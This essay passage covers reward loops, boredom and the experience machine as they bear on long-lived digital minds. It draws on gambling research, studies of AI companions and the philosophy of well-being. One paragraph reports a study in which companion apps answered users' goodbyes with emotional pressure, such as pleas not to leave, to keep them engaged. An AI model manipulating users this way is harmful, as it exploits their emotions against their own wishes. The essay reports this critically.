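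The speed of play matters too. British rules require at least 2.5 seconds between spins of an online slot, which allows 1,440 an hour. In an experiment with 1,002 online roulette players, described by CQUniversity, researchers lengthened the average time between spins from 21 seconds to 89, and the players on the slower game gambled less. However, in an earlier experiment reported in *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, people preferred fast machines and played more games on them, but spent no more overall. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) reported less intense play on British online slots after a set of changes that included the speed limit, though the reduction can't be attributed to the speed limit alone.

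Schüll calls slowing the machines "wrongheaded" because players might stay longer and lose the same amount. The roulette result is evidence against the claim that they would lose as much money. But a mind with thousands of years to lose is harmed mainly by the time it spends at the machine, and a slower machine could keep it there longer even if it lost less money.

### Endless feeds and AI companions

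An endless feed of short videos resembles a slot machine in some ways, since each swipe takes a moment and good videos turn up occasionally and unpredictably. *Can't Stop* (2026), a week-long study of 104 people, cites findings that unpleasant feelings often begin after 10 to 20 minutes on a phone, and that endless scrolling dominates sessions longer than ten minutes. This hints that people still want the feed after they stop liking it, though a tired person may also keep scrolling because nothing better is at hand. Both this study and *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), which followed 72 people for a week, measured how long people continued after an interruption. Neither varied the feed's rewards, so they can't show whether unpredictability keeps people scrolling.

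It is also unclear how many people are stuck. *Social media addiction*, a study of how such use relates to personality and distress, cites an analysis in which estimates of addiction ranged from 0 to 82 per cent. The average was 5, 13 or 25 per cent, depending on how strictly addiction was defined.

The evidence on AI companions is better because researchers have run large randomised trials. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

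After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness, which Kirk and colleagues treated as a sign of wanting, grew over the month. By their measures, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and 45 per cent came to both want and like it more. Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

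Some people would fall into the 23 per cent by chance, since anyone's ratings vary over a month, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up wanting it more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional and personal matters. Attachment peaked when relationship-seeking was at about half strength, so a designer who wants to keep people using it may do better with a moderate reward than with an extreme one.

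These effects are real, but they are much too weak to count as a trap. The participants had agreed to talk to the AI every weekday, so continuing to do so doesn't show that they couldn't stop. Feeling rather sad at a goodbye is also far less serious than sleeping in a van outside a casino.

Companies can also try to keep users who are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user on popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37 per cent of cases the companion answered with emotional pressure, such as a plea not to leave or an offer to show a selfie. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics that prolonged these conversations also made people more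 inclined to give up the app altogether.

Heavy use alone is poor evidence of compulsion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness, dependence or problematic use. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for about 28. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

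People who seek out AI companions don't usually spend their days with them either. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users in which only 15 per cent logged on daily and more than 90 per cent said their sessions lasted under an hour. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that, among 1,131 users of Character.AI, intense use went with low wellbeing in people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. Intense users who found it meaningful, or took pride in it, scored well. Someone who wants to stop but keeps going, despite losing a lot by it, shows a better sign of compulsion than long hours, as Patsy did when she missed meals with her family because of her machines.

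### Loops that someone else runs

Patsy chose to sit down at the machine, although other people had designed it to keep her there, whereas Skinner's pigeons had no choice about entering the box. A long-lived mind might be in the pigeons' position if it ran on a computer that someone else controlled.

One such case, raised on GreaterWrong, is an AI built to increase human happiness that wireheads people without asking them. An owner of digital minds would have subtler options. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that economic pressure could lead owners to erase minds frequently and replace them with newer editions. An owner who can do this can also restore an old edition. They could run an emulation from nine to ten in the morning, reset it to its nine o'clock state and run the hour again, and every run would seem like the first to the emulation.

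Given a working emulation, this would require only a complete saved copy, the hardware to run it, and control over what the emulation can see. The owner would have to fake or keep out anything that showed that time had passed, such as a clock, a newspaper or a friend who had visibly aged. That is easy in a sealed virtual world and harder if the emulation talks to outsiders. The hours need not be identical, since an emulation that met a different customer each time would still not remember the others.

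Perhaps an emulation works best in the first hour after a holiday, so its owner restores it to that hour whenever it gets tired. The owner wouldn't have to be cruel, or even interested in the emulation's pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, an hour takes 3.6 seconds, so the same hour could run nearly 8.8 million times in a year. The emulation's own reward might play no part in the repetition, because the hour repeats only when the owner restarts it.

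Warning the emulation in advance would not help. If it had heard of the danger before the owner saved its state, it would remember the warning in every run and might reasonably suspect that it had lived the hour before. But it would have the same evidence in the millionth run as in the first, so it would never become more certain. If it found proof halfway through, the reset would erase the discovery. Even if it were sure, it could not stop the loop, because only the owner decides whether the hour runs again.

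An emulation that is offered the chance to repeat a perfect afternoon is easier to protect than one whose owner forces it into a loop. It makes its first decision before any reset, so a timely warning can lead it to refuse. In an imposed loop, the warning has to reach someone outside who can stop the owner. For instance, an inspector might notice that the owner had paid for a thousand years of computing to run a mind that believed it was forty years old.

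## Boredom, habituation and forgetting: what normally ends a loop

After someone eats a few chocolates, the next one tastes less good, their stomach feels full, and they start to think about something else. People leave most of their pleasures this way, without deciding to and without being warned. If a mind stayed in a reward loop for a thousand years, something must have gone wrong with the processes that usually end repetition.

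There are at least four of these processes, and they respond to different things.

| Brake | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Satiety | Signals from the body that it has had enough | The thing loses its appeal until the need returns |
| Habituation | A stimulus that continues or recurs unchanged | The response fades, and a break or a change restores it |
| Tolerance | Strong or prolonged stimulation of the same cells | The same dose has less effect |
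| Boredom | A gap between how engaged a mind is and how engaged it wants to be | The mind grows restless and looks for something else |

Reward loops can get past satiety, habituation and tolerance fairly easily. Electrical stimulation of the brain rarely produces satiety. People habituate to what stays the same, but slot machines and video feeds keep changing what comes next. Tolerance weakens the pleasure of a drug, but a user who still wants it may take more.

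### What boredom responds to

*In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) argues that repetition only partly explains boredom. On this account, people get bored when they leave a "Goldilocks zone" in which a task suits both their abilities and what they want to be doing. Something new can be boring if it makes no sense, like a lecture in an unknown language. A regular family meal can mean a lot to the people eating it, even though little about it is new.

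Boredom can be a strong motive. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment in which people sat in an empty room with only their thoughts. Many disliked this so much that they gave themselves electric shocks, although they had felt the shock beforehand and said they would pay to avoid another. In a different experiment, people in a room with things like a half-finished Lego puzzle, which they were not supposed to touch, were more bored than people in an empty room. Boredom therefore seems to depend partly on what else a person could be doing, so a mind alone with its lever may be less bored than one that also has friends and unread books nearby.

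Boredom may be an unreliable safeguard for other reasons too. Danckert and Elpidorou note that people don't get bored with familiar tasks that produce flow, a state of complete absorption. The zone that Schüll's gamblers wanted sounds much like flow, so boredom may protect the most vulnerable players least. Boredom can also push people into loops, since researchers have linked it to gambling and alcohol misuse. And people who get bored very easily often do nothing useful about it.

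### Could a mind switch the brakes off?

An emulation has no stomach, so it could do without satiety. *Against the inevitability of habituation to continuous bliss* discusses whether it could also do without habituation and tolerance. According to GreaterWrong, a writer using the name CanYouFeelTheBenefits posted the essay on 1 October 2025. It answers the common objection that people would get used to permanent happiness, as they get used to a nice smell or lose interest in a delicious dish by the tenth bite.

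Pleasures fade because of particular changes in brain cells. If dopamine neurons fire too much, the density of one type of dopamine receptor, called D2, falls. If glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, stays high, the connections between neurons become less sensitive. Our brains happen to work this way, but a designer who could prevent or alter these changes could in principle keep a mind in bliss indefinitely.

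This seems logically right, since nothing in the idea of pleasure requires it to fade. Olds's experiments don't show whether bliss would last, because the rats' steady lever pressing is evidence only that they wanted the stimulation, not that they enjoyed it.

Pleasure might also fade without any change in the brain's receptors. Under the learning rule described earlier, the error shrinks almost to zero as the brain comes to expect a steady reward. If felt pleasure depended on this error, it would fade too. The designer could keep the error large for a while by raising the reward every time, but endless bliss would require preventing the mind from learning to expect the reward. However, it is far from clear that pleasure does depend on the error, since liking and learning are separate processes.

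Tampering with these mechanisms in living tissue would also be dangerous, because too much glutamate for too long can kill neurons. An emulation has no cells to protect, and a programmer could hold its sensitivity constant. But the programmer would have to be selective, because habituation also lets people stop noticing their shoes and the hum of the fridge, and a mind without any habituation would struggle to attend to anything.

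The October 2025 argument doesn't address boredom, which depends on more than the strength of a pleasure. A mind could still be restless even if its pleasure never faded. But an emulation that could edit its sensitivity to reward could presumably edit its restlessness too, and it would have an obvious motive to do so, because boredom is unpleasant.

### The woman who was bored at 342

Philosophers have mostly worried about the opposite problem, that a long life would be too boring. Bernard Williams's essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a sixteenth-century court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. At 342, she has in effect been 42 for three centuries. Everything has become joyless to her, and she says that singing and silence are the same in the end. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

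Williams thought that any human being would end up like this. His argument relies on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Other desires are conditional on being alive. Someone may want food or a painkiller tomorrow if she is still alive, without much wanting to be alive. A person with a settled character can have only so many categorical desires, and a long enough life will use them up. If her character changes enough to supply new ones, she may have no reason to look forward to that life as her own.

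The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 paper, which appeared in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* ("Why Immortality Is Not So Bad"). He agrees that some pleasures are self-exhausting, as climbing a mountain might be for someone who only wanted to prove they could. But he thinks others are repeatable, and that a varied supply of them, spread out properly, could keep an immortal from tedium. In *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (Big Questions Online, 2014), he gives food, wine, music, sex, prayer and meditation as examples. He also doubts that we would run out of projects. By the time we had cured today's diseases there would be new ones, and other people would go on writing novels while we read the old ones. But he says anything can be boring "if pursued without a break".

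Some experimental evidence supports Fischer. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), the psychologist Ed O'Brien found that people underestimate how much they will enjoy doing something again. Some even gave something up to avoid a repeat that would have been at least as enjoyable as the new thing they got instead. The size of the misjudgment depended on how complex the experience was, and it seems to arise because a repeat contains details people missed the first time. Those details make a second museum visit more enjoyable, but they would add much less to the ten-thousandth visit and hardly anything to an activity as simple as pressing a lever.

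August Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, takes a position between Williams and Fischer. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row will be sick of it, but may love it again in a few months. After a hundred viewings, they may have exhausted everything in it that they care about. Gorman calls this "insurmountable boredom" and worries that an immortal could come to feel it about life as a whole. An endless supply of new novels wouldn't necessarily help, because people can't always make themselves take an interest. Gorman might want to share a grandmother's passion for opera, go many times, and still not care for it. Some goals, such as painting one's best picture so far, can never run out, but nobody knows whether they would still care about them in their five-thousandth year.

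Makropulos stopped because she was bored. If she had been able to remove her boredom, she might have sung the same song for ten thousand years and told everyone she was happy. Fischer's immortal avoids boredom by moving between good things and returning to each one refreshed. A mind in a reward loop does one thing without a break, which even Fischer thinks would be boring, but it keeps going because it can no longer feel bored.

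### Peer and the table legs

Peer, a software person in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), is in roughly this condition. *Complex Novelty* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes the passage about him. Peer makes table legs. He has 162,329 of them in a warehouse and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. If each leg took an hour and he worked ten hours a day, he would have been at it for about 44 years and would have about ten more to go.

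Before this he studied the human brain for 67 years, wrote more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets, and later contributed new results to group theory, a branch of mathematics. Each pursuit absorbed him completely while it lasted, and none ended because he tired of it. A supervising program, his exoself, imposes a new vocation on him at random intervals. Without this safeguard he might carve forever.

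Peer has changed himself so that carving table legs is deeply satisfying, and he has no tendency to tire of it. This isn't quite wireheading, because he has to carve a leg to get the satisfaction. He thinks his next change of vocation is overdue. If the exoself has the same small chance of acting every day, this is the gambler's fallacy, and his 44 years of carving haven't made the change any more likely.

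Yudkowsky finds the passage horrifying because the latest table leg teaches Peer nothing he couldn't have learned from the others. If Peer is prepared to edit himself to love carving them, he might as well edit himself to love noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky also takes the passage to imply that a mind could run out of better things to do. He argues that this is unlikely by considering "Fun Space", all the problems that are hard enough to interest a mind and easy enough for it to solve. Learning uses up this space. Someone solving their first Rubik's Cube may discover a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, which they can't discover again on a later cube. But learning also brings harder problems within reach, and more intelligent minds can reach more of them, including puzzles like the Rubik's Cube that a chimpanzee will never use up or enjoy solving.

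The busy beaver problem offers a mathematical reason to hope that there is always some new kind of behaviour to discover. It asks for the longest time that a simple computer with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. For one to five states the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps, and no single program can work out the answer for every number of states. Yudkowsky calls the argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and allows that a life spent studying slightly larger machines might not appeal to everyone.

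One of his readers couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem would be better than carving yet another table leg. This serious objection resembles Gorman's point about opera: an unlimited supply of problems is no use to someone who doesn't care about the answers. Another reader pointed out that the exoself chooses vocations at random, so Peer's carving isn't evidence that he had run out of other things to do. That fits the passage better than Yudkowsky's reading does, and it makes Peer's condition more worrying, because he could go back to mathematics at any time but has no wish to.

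A mind might also end up making table legs through gradual change. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), reports that Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art to appreciate. He suggests that they could slightly change their standards of what is interesting each time this happened. Each change would be small, but enough of them could leave the person making table legs, as Peer does.

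### Do people need novelty?

Yudkowsky thinks some repetition shouldn't be boring, such as breathing, or thinking, which is always the same activity but has endlessly different content. He wants boredom to apply to things between these two, such as playing one level of a video game again and again. He also thinks it's a mistake to assume that every intelligent mind gets bored. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) imagines aliens who have no desire for novelty and devote their whole civilisation to playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they have found.

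Leaving a rewarding activity to try something new could be rational. Suppose a mind has an activity worth 8 a day. Trying something new is worth only 5 that day, but has a 1 per cent chance of revealing an activity worth 10 a day. The trial loses 3 that day and gains an average of 0.02 for each day the mind has left, so it is worthwhile if the mind has more than 150 days to live. A long life can therefore be a reason to explore. But if the present activity is already worth 10 and nothing can be better, exploring gains nothing, however long the mind lives. An electrode that sets the reward signal to its maximum puts a mind in this position, unless the mind values novelty for its own sake.

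Several readers doubted that people care about novelty as much as Yudkowsky does. The economist Robin Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year. They may want a new car every year, but for the status rather than to learn anything from it. Another reader contrasted people who play Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the latest Final Fantasy.

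Someone asked Hanson whether these contented people really eat the same food every day and see the same film every time they go to the cinema. Others suggested that devoted Mario Kart players notice finer details than newcomers, or that they are really enjoying their friends' company. One participant objected that calling repeated viewings of the same film "novelty" stretches the word far beyond its usual meaning.

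Hanson is probably right that many people need little novelty, which counts against Williams and makes a contented routine poor evidence that someone is trapped. But unlike Peer, who can't get tired of table legs, a man who has gone bowling every Thursday for fifty years could still get tired of it, especially if his friends stopped coming.

### Must a finite mind repeat itself?

A mathematical argument also shows that some minds must eventually repeat themselves, whatever they want. Suppose a mind and everything it interacts with form a closed, deterministic system, in which nothing enters from outside and each state determines the next. If the system has *n* bits of memory, it has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps it must return to an earlier one. From there it repeats the same sequence forever.

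A system with three bits has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose the rule is to square the current number, add 1, and take the remainder after dividing by 8. Starting from 0, the system goes to 1 and then alternates between 2 and 5 forever. It visits only four of its eight states, so 2<sup>*n*</sup> is an upper limit and repetition can start much sooner. The system also cannot detect the repetition, because any record of having been at 2 before would have to be in its memory, and it would then be in a different state.

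Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Immortal's Dilemma* (2015) argues that a being with a truly endless life must either repeat the same things forever without remembering them or keep expanding into new experiences. Those experiences would eventually become so alien that it is questionable whether the being would still be the same person.

For lives of thousands of years, the limit hardly matters. A system with a hundred bits of memory, enough to store about twelve letters of text, could run at a trillion steps a second for 40 billion years before it had to repeat a state. That is about three times the age of the universe. If a brain holds something like a thousand trillion bits (a rough guess), its number of possible states has about 300 trillion digits.

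The limit also concerns exact states, and a mind can be stuck without repeating one. Valenstein and Beer's rat pressed its lever about 840,000 times. A twenty-bit counter could give each press a different number, so a mind with such a counter could repeat the same act that many times without repeating an exact state. On the other hand, a closed system might take a billion varied years to return to its starting state, and nobody in it would be stuck in the ordinary sense.

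A mind whose memory keeps growing never has to repeat a state. A mind that receives new input may return to an old state, but different input can then lead it to a new one. An endless life also need not include every possible experience. One of Schwitzgebel's commenters gave the example of the decimal 1.010011000111…, which has longer and longer runs of zeros and ones. It never settles into a repeating pattern and never contains a 9.

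### The goldfish pool

A finite mind would start to forget long before it ran out of states. Schwitzgebel borrows an example from a Neil Gaiman story, in which a character describes ornamental carp swimming round a small pool. The fish remember only about thirty seconds, so every lap surprises them, and fish that have known each other for a hundred years meet as strangers. Schwitzgebel thinks immortal humans would be in a milder version of this position. Their brains could hold only so much, so they would eventually forget almost everything and could enjoy it all afresh, though they might keep their personalities and a few central memories.

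Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, also argues that fading memory would let very long lives avoid boredom. Gorman is less sure, because people remember their graduation far better than an ordinary day a week or two after it, so the pursuits they most enjoyed might be the slowest to become fresh again. Someone could take a pill to erase the memory of mastering chess, but learning it again might then seem futile. If the pill also erased the memory of taking it, the sense of futility would go, but the break in the person's mental life might be so large that the person now enjoying chess would be someone else.

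Boredom depends on remembering earlier repetitions, so forgetting prevents it and weakens one of the things that can end a reward loop. How much this matters depends on how many different experiences the person cycles through. A person who returns to chess after a thousand years has different friends and different skills, and may well play differently. An emulation that resets itself to noon to enjoy the same perfect afternoon repeats only one experience. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether cycling through many experiences would be better than repeating a single peak experience forever. The answer depends partly on whether an unremembered repeat adds any value, and he sets out four views on that question in *Duplicating the Universe* (2015).

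Schwitzgebel guesses that a goldfish, if asked, would be delighted to keep swimming. But it would give the same answer on the millionth lap as on the first, so its answer is little help in judging whether it has swum for long enough. In the discussion below *The Immortal's Dilemma*, he mentions a real case. An acquaintance's mother, who had severe amnesia, kept begging to go to Las Vegas, saying she never got to go there any more. Her son took her, and on the day they came home she begged to go again. Only her son could take the last trip into account in deciding whether she needed another.

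## Whether life in a loop would be bad for the one living it

A reward loop may not be bad for a mind that never gets bored with it and never wants to leave. Yudkowsky was horrified that Peer spent his time carving table legs, but Peer loved doing it. Whether Peer's life was going badly depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that.

To compare their answers, suppose an architect, running as an emulation, switches on a device that keeps her in intense, uniform bliss for a million years. She doesn't suffer or get bored, but she also never designs another building or speaks to her friends again. Nobody forces her to do this and nobody depends on her, so we can ignore what she might owe others.

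The serious worry is that her life in the loop is much worse for her than the million years she could have had instead. Hardly anyone would say that her life, like one of constant pain, is worse than no life at all.

### Three theories of a good life

According to hedonism about well-being, only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. Money, knowledge and friends matter only if they bring pleasure or prevent pain. On this view the architect is doing extremely well. If her bliss gives her 10 units of well-being a year and a happy ordinary life averages 5, she gets twice as much well-being from her million years as she would have got by staying with her friends.

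The best defence of this verdict is that she doesn't feel that anything is missing. She isn't lonely, and she doesn't regret the buildings. Only people looking at her life from outside complain, and much of their horror may come from details that aren't part of the example, such as Portenoy's patient neglecting her family and wearing a sore into her finger.

Desire-satisfaction theories imply instead that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want, rather than just believing they have. If the architect wanted to finish a concert hall and watch her sister's children grow up, she has failed to get two things that mattered to her, but she has succeeded if she had thought carefully and wanted bliss more than anything else. Once the device is on, she presumably wants only for it to continue, and it is hard to say whether her earlier or later wishes should count.

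This theory is attractive because it lets people decide what is good for them. But it is awkward for a mind that can modify itself, because the architect could either satisfy her desire for a concert hall by building one or delete the desire. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That helps if the architect didn't understand what she was giving up, but it helps less if she understood perfectly and edited herself anyway.

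Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A typical list includes knowledge, friendship, achievement and pleasure. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly counted the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and relationships between people among "the best things in life". The architect has an enormous amount of pleasure but nothing else on the list.

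People who find lists arbitrary could consider what they would want for their children. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974, including a passage published in 1989) describes someone who is very happy because of deceptions they never detect. Their friends only pretend to admire their work, their partner is unfaithful and their children detest them. Few parents would wish this life on a child, although it feels wonderful to the person living it. A hedonist has to say that the deception does the child no harm unless it leads to less pleasure. A list theorist can say that the child is missing real love and achievement, but then has to explain how these benefit someone who gets no satisfaction from them.

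### The oyster, the potatoes and the mollusc

A list that includes pleasure doesn't settle the architect's case, because a million years of intense pleasure might make up for the lack of everything else on it. Philosophers have invented several hypothetical choices to test whether enough of one good can make up for missing the others.

In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (Crisp, 1997), a soul waiting to be born must choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which will feel only mild sensual pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks to be Haydn, the angel in charge offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. A hedonist who values a life by multiplying its pleasure by its length must choose the oyster if its life is long enough.

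Parfit's version is about his own future. He could live another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or live for ever in a Drab Eternity, with nothing bad in it and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. If each day of the Century is worth 100 and each drab day 0.01, the Century is worth 3.65 million in total, and the Drab Eternity overtakes it after a million years.

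Parfit would still choose the Century. He accepts that every drab day has some value, but thinks no number of them could be as good as the Century, because the two differ in kind. John Stuart Mill had made a similar claim about human pleasures and those of a pig. Henry Sidgwick replied that comparing the quality of pleasures must in the end mean comparing their quantity.

A series of small exchanges creates a difficulty for Parfit's position. Someone could exchange the Century for two centuries that are very slightly less wonderful, which sounds like an improvement, then exchange those for four that are slightly less wonderful again, and so on. If every exchange is an improvement, the person ends up with muzak and potatoes for an immense time and should be glad of it. To avoid this conclusion, Parfit must hold that at least one exchange makes the life worse, even though it doubles the life's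 length and lowers its quality only slightly.

Parfit discusses a similar chain in his work on overpopulation. He suggests that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, can be a change for the worse even if it greatly benefits people overall. He thinks this is plausible only near the beginning of the chain. Near the end, the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, which nobody would give up much to keep. In a single life, the exchanges to refuse would be the early ones, in which the person would lose things as good as Mozart's music.

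The oyster and the potatoes are imperfect comparisons for the architect's life, because their pleasures are feeble and hers is intense. Plato's *Philebus* has a better test. Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would be content to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates points out that without memory he couldn't remember having enjoyed himself, without true judgement he wouldn't realise he was enjoying himself now, and without reasoning he couldn't predict that he would enjoy himself later. Socrates concludes that he would be living the life of a mollusc rather than a human being, and Protarchus can't think of a reply.

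A modern hedonist could reply that a baby enjoys a tickle without judging that it is enjoying itself, so a lack of thought doesn't have to make a pleasure weaker. The mollusc's missing thoughts are a loss only if thinking is good in itself, or if the pleasures of memory and anticipation would have added to the total. The architect's device could presumably make up any such shortfall in pleasure. But Socrates also describes a life of pure intelligence without pleasure, which Protarchus doesn't want either, and the two agree that a mixture is better than either alone. This favours a list of goods that includes both pleasure and thought, though it doesn't settle how much bliss would compensate for a life without thinking.

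### Nozick's machine, step by step

Nozick's experience machine gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They don't know they are in the machine, and might think they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Its users have far more varied lives than the architect, but if they are missing something because they are cut off from the world, she is missing it too.

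His argument against hedonism can be set out like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside makes it better or worse for the person living it.
2. A life in the machine would feel better from the inside than an ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, people would be better off in the machine.
4. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, even if the machine worked perfectly and nobody outside needed them.
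5. The best explanation is that something other than felt experience is good for people, and they recognise this.
6. So hedonism is probably false.

The word "probably" is necessary because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, the fact that most people value contact with reality doesn't prove that it is valuable, just as the fact that most people value wealth doesn't prove that it is wrong not to value it. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so hedonists can resist it by finding a better explanation for why people refuse the machine.

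Nozick suggests that we want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has been in the tank for years is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagines a "transformation machine" that gives its user any character they want, and a "result machine" that produces any effect the user would have had on the world. He thinks we would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

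In the 1989 passage, Nozick says that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, which makes him more of an objective-list theorist than a desire theorist. His view therefore avoids a problem for desire theories, which imply that the experience machine would be good for people who want to plug in. Desire theories usually seem safe from the experience machine because plugging in would frustrate most people's desire to live in the real world. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions whether they are.

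Nozick has no objection to a short visit, which could teach a person something or give them pleasures that are fine in limited doses. He would presumably let the architect have a blissful weekend. He also thinks the shape of a life matters, since most people would prefer happiness that rises over the years to the same total amount that declines, and would give up some of the total to get it. The architect's happiness stays at 10. A life that rose steadily from 8 to 11 could be better by Nozick's standards, even though it would average only 9.5.

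### What people choose

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (2020), 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers said that, like Nozick, they wouldn't enter the experience machine, and 13 per cent said they would. But those who refused may have had reasons other than wanting contact with reality.

The main suspected cause is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) gives the example of students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about one in ten swapped, although swapping was free. People with this bias would refuse the machine simply because it meant leaving the life they knew.

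De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a computer program, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. One version said nothing about their real life, another said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to students and also tried to write a less biased version, in which a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine far more. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tried two more versions on American adults. The table combines Weijers's results with De Brigard's, as reported by The Chronicle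 of Higher Education. De Brigard's versions are the three that begin inside the machine.

| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ordinary life for Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 24 | 46% |
| Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 87% |
| Leave the machine for a rich life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Choose for Boris | 82 | 55% |
| Enter a machine that one has tried before | 140 | 42% |
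| The same, when all one's family and friends have entered their own machines | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have known, whether it is real or virtual. His results suggest that familiarity matters, because otherwise more people should have wanted to go to Monaco. But if familiarity alone mattered, almost everyone should have stayed in the machine, and 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real life chose to leave. With groups this small, the percentages could easily be off by 20 points. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so it is hard to tell how much reversing the story changed their answers.

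In Weijers's results, support for the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and the version about Boris. Intermediate versions showed that 16 of these points came from removing distractions, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from making the stranger's past half real and half virtual. Only the last change targeted status quo bias alone, so as a rough estimate, this bias may account for less than a third of the increase, or somewhat more if choosing for a stranger also weakens it.

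Other people also seem to matter a great deal. Support for the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when a person's family and friends were already in machines of their own, even though the person would meet only simulated copies of them. Many who refuse the machine may be more attached to particular people than to reality in general.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris was happier in the machine, so someone could choose it for him while still thinking that reality had some value. Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and showed it to 81 people, of whom 73 chose reality. The form had no option for people who thought it made no difference, though only one of the 73 wrote that it didn't. But even someone who was 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose reality when both lives are equally happy, in case hedonism is false.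 The result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it shows little about how much pleasure they would give up for it.

People also object less when bliss doesn't require losing contact with reality. Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes a person feel much better without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the share of people who would accept rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

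None of these experiments offered anyone the architect's life. Even the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris were choosing a life of remarkable experiences, with goals to strive for and occasional grief. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that these stories all fail to test hedonism because they offer so much besides pleasure. When Inglis offered people only pleasure, most rejected it. Status quo bias may also have influenced them, since it makes people outside a loop reluctant to enter, but it would also make people inside one reluctant to leave the life they know.

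### Is the millionth afternoon worth anything?

The emulation that resets itself to noon lives the same perfect afternoon again and again, with exactly the same thoughts. It enjoys each repetition as much as the first, so a hedonist who claims that it gains nothing after the first few thousand needs to explain why the later ones don't count.

In 2006 Nick Bostrom discussed a similar puzzle about two brains that are in exactly the same state at the same time. According to what he calls Duplication, there are two experiences, so if they are pleasant there is twice as much pleasure. According to Unification, there is only one experience, which both brains produce. Bostrom argues for Duplication. He points out that the universe may be so large that every possible experience is already occurring somewhere. If so, Unification would imply that relieving someone's pain doesn't reduce the pain in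 the universe, since the same pain would still exist elsewhere.

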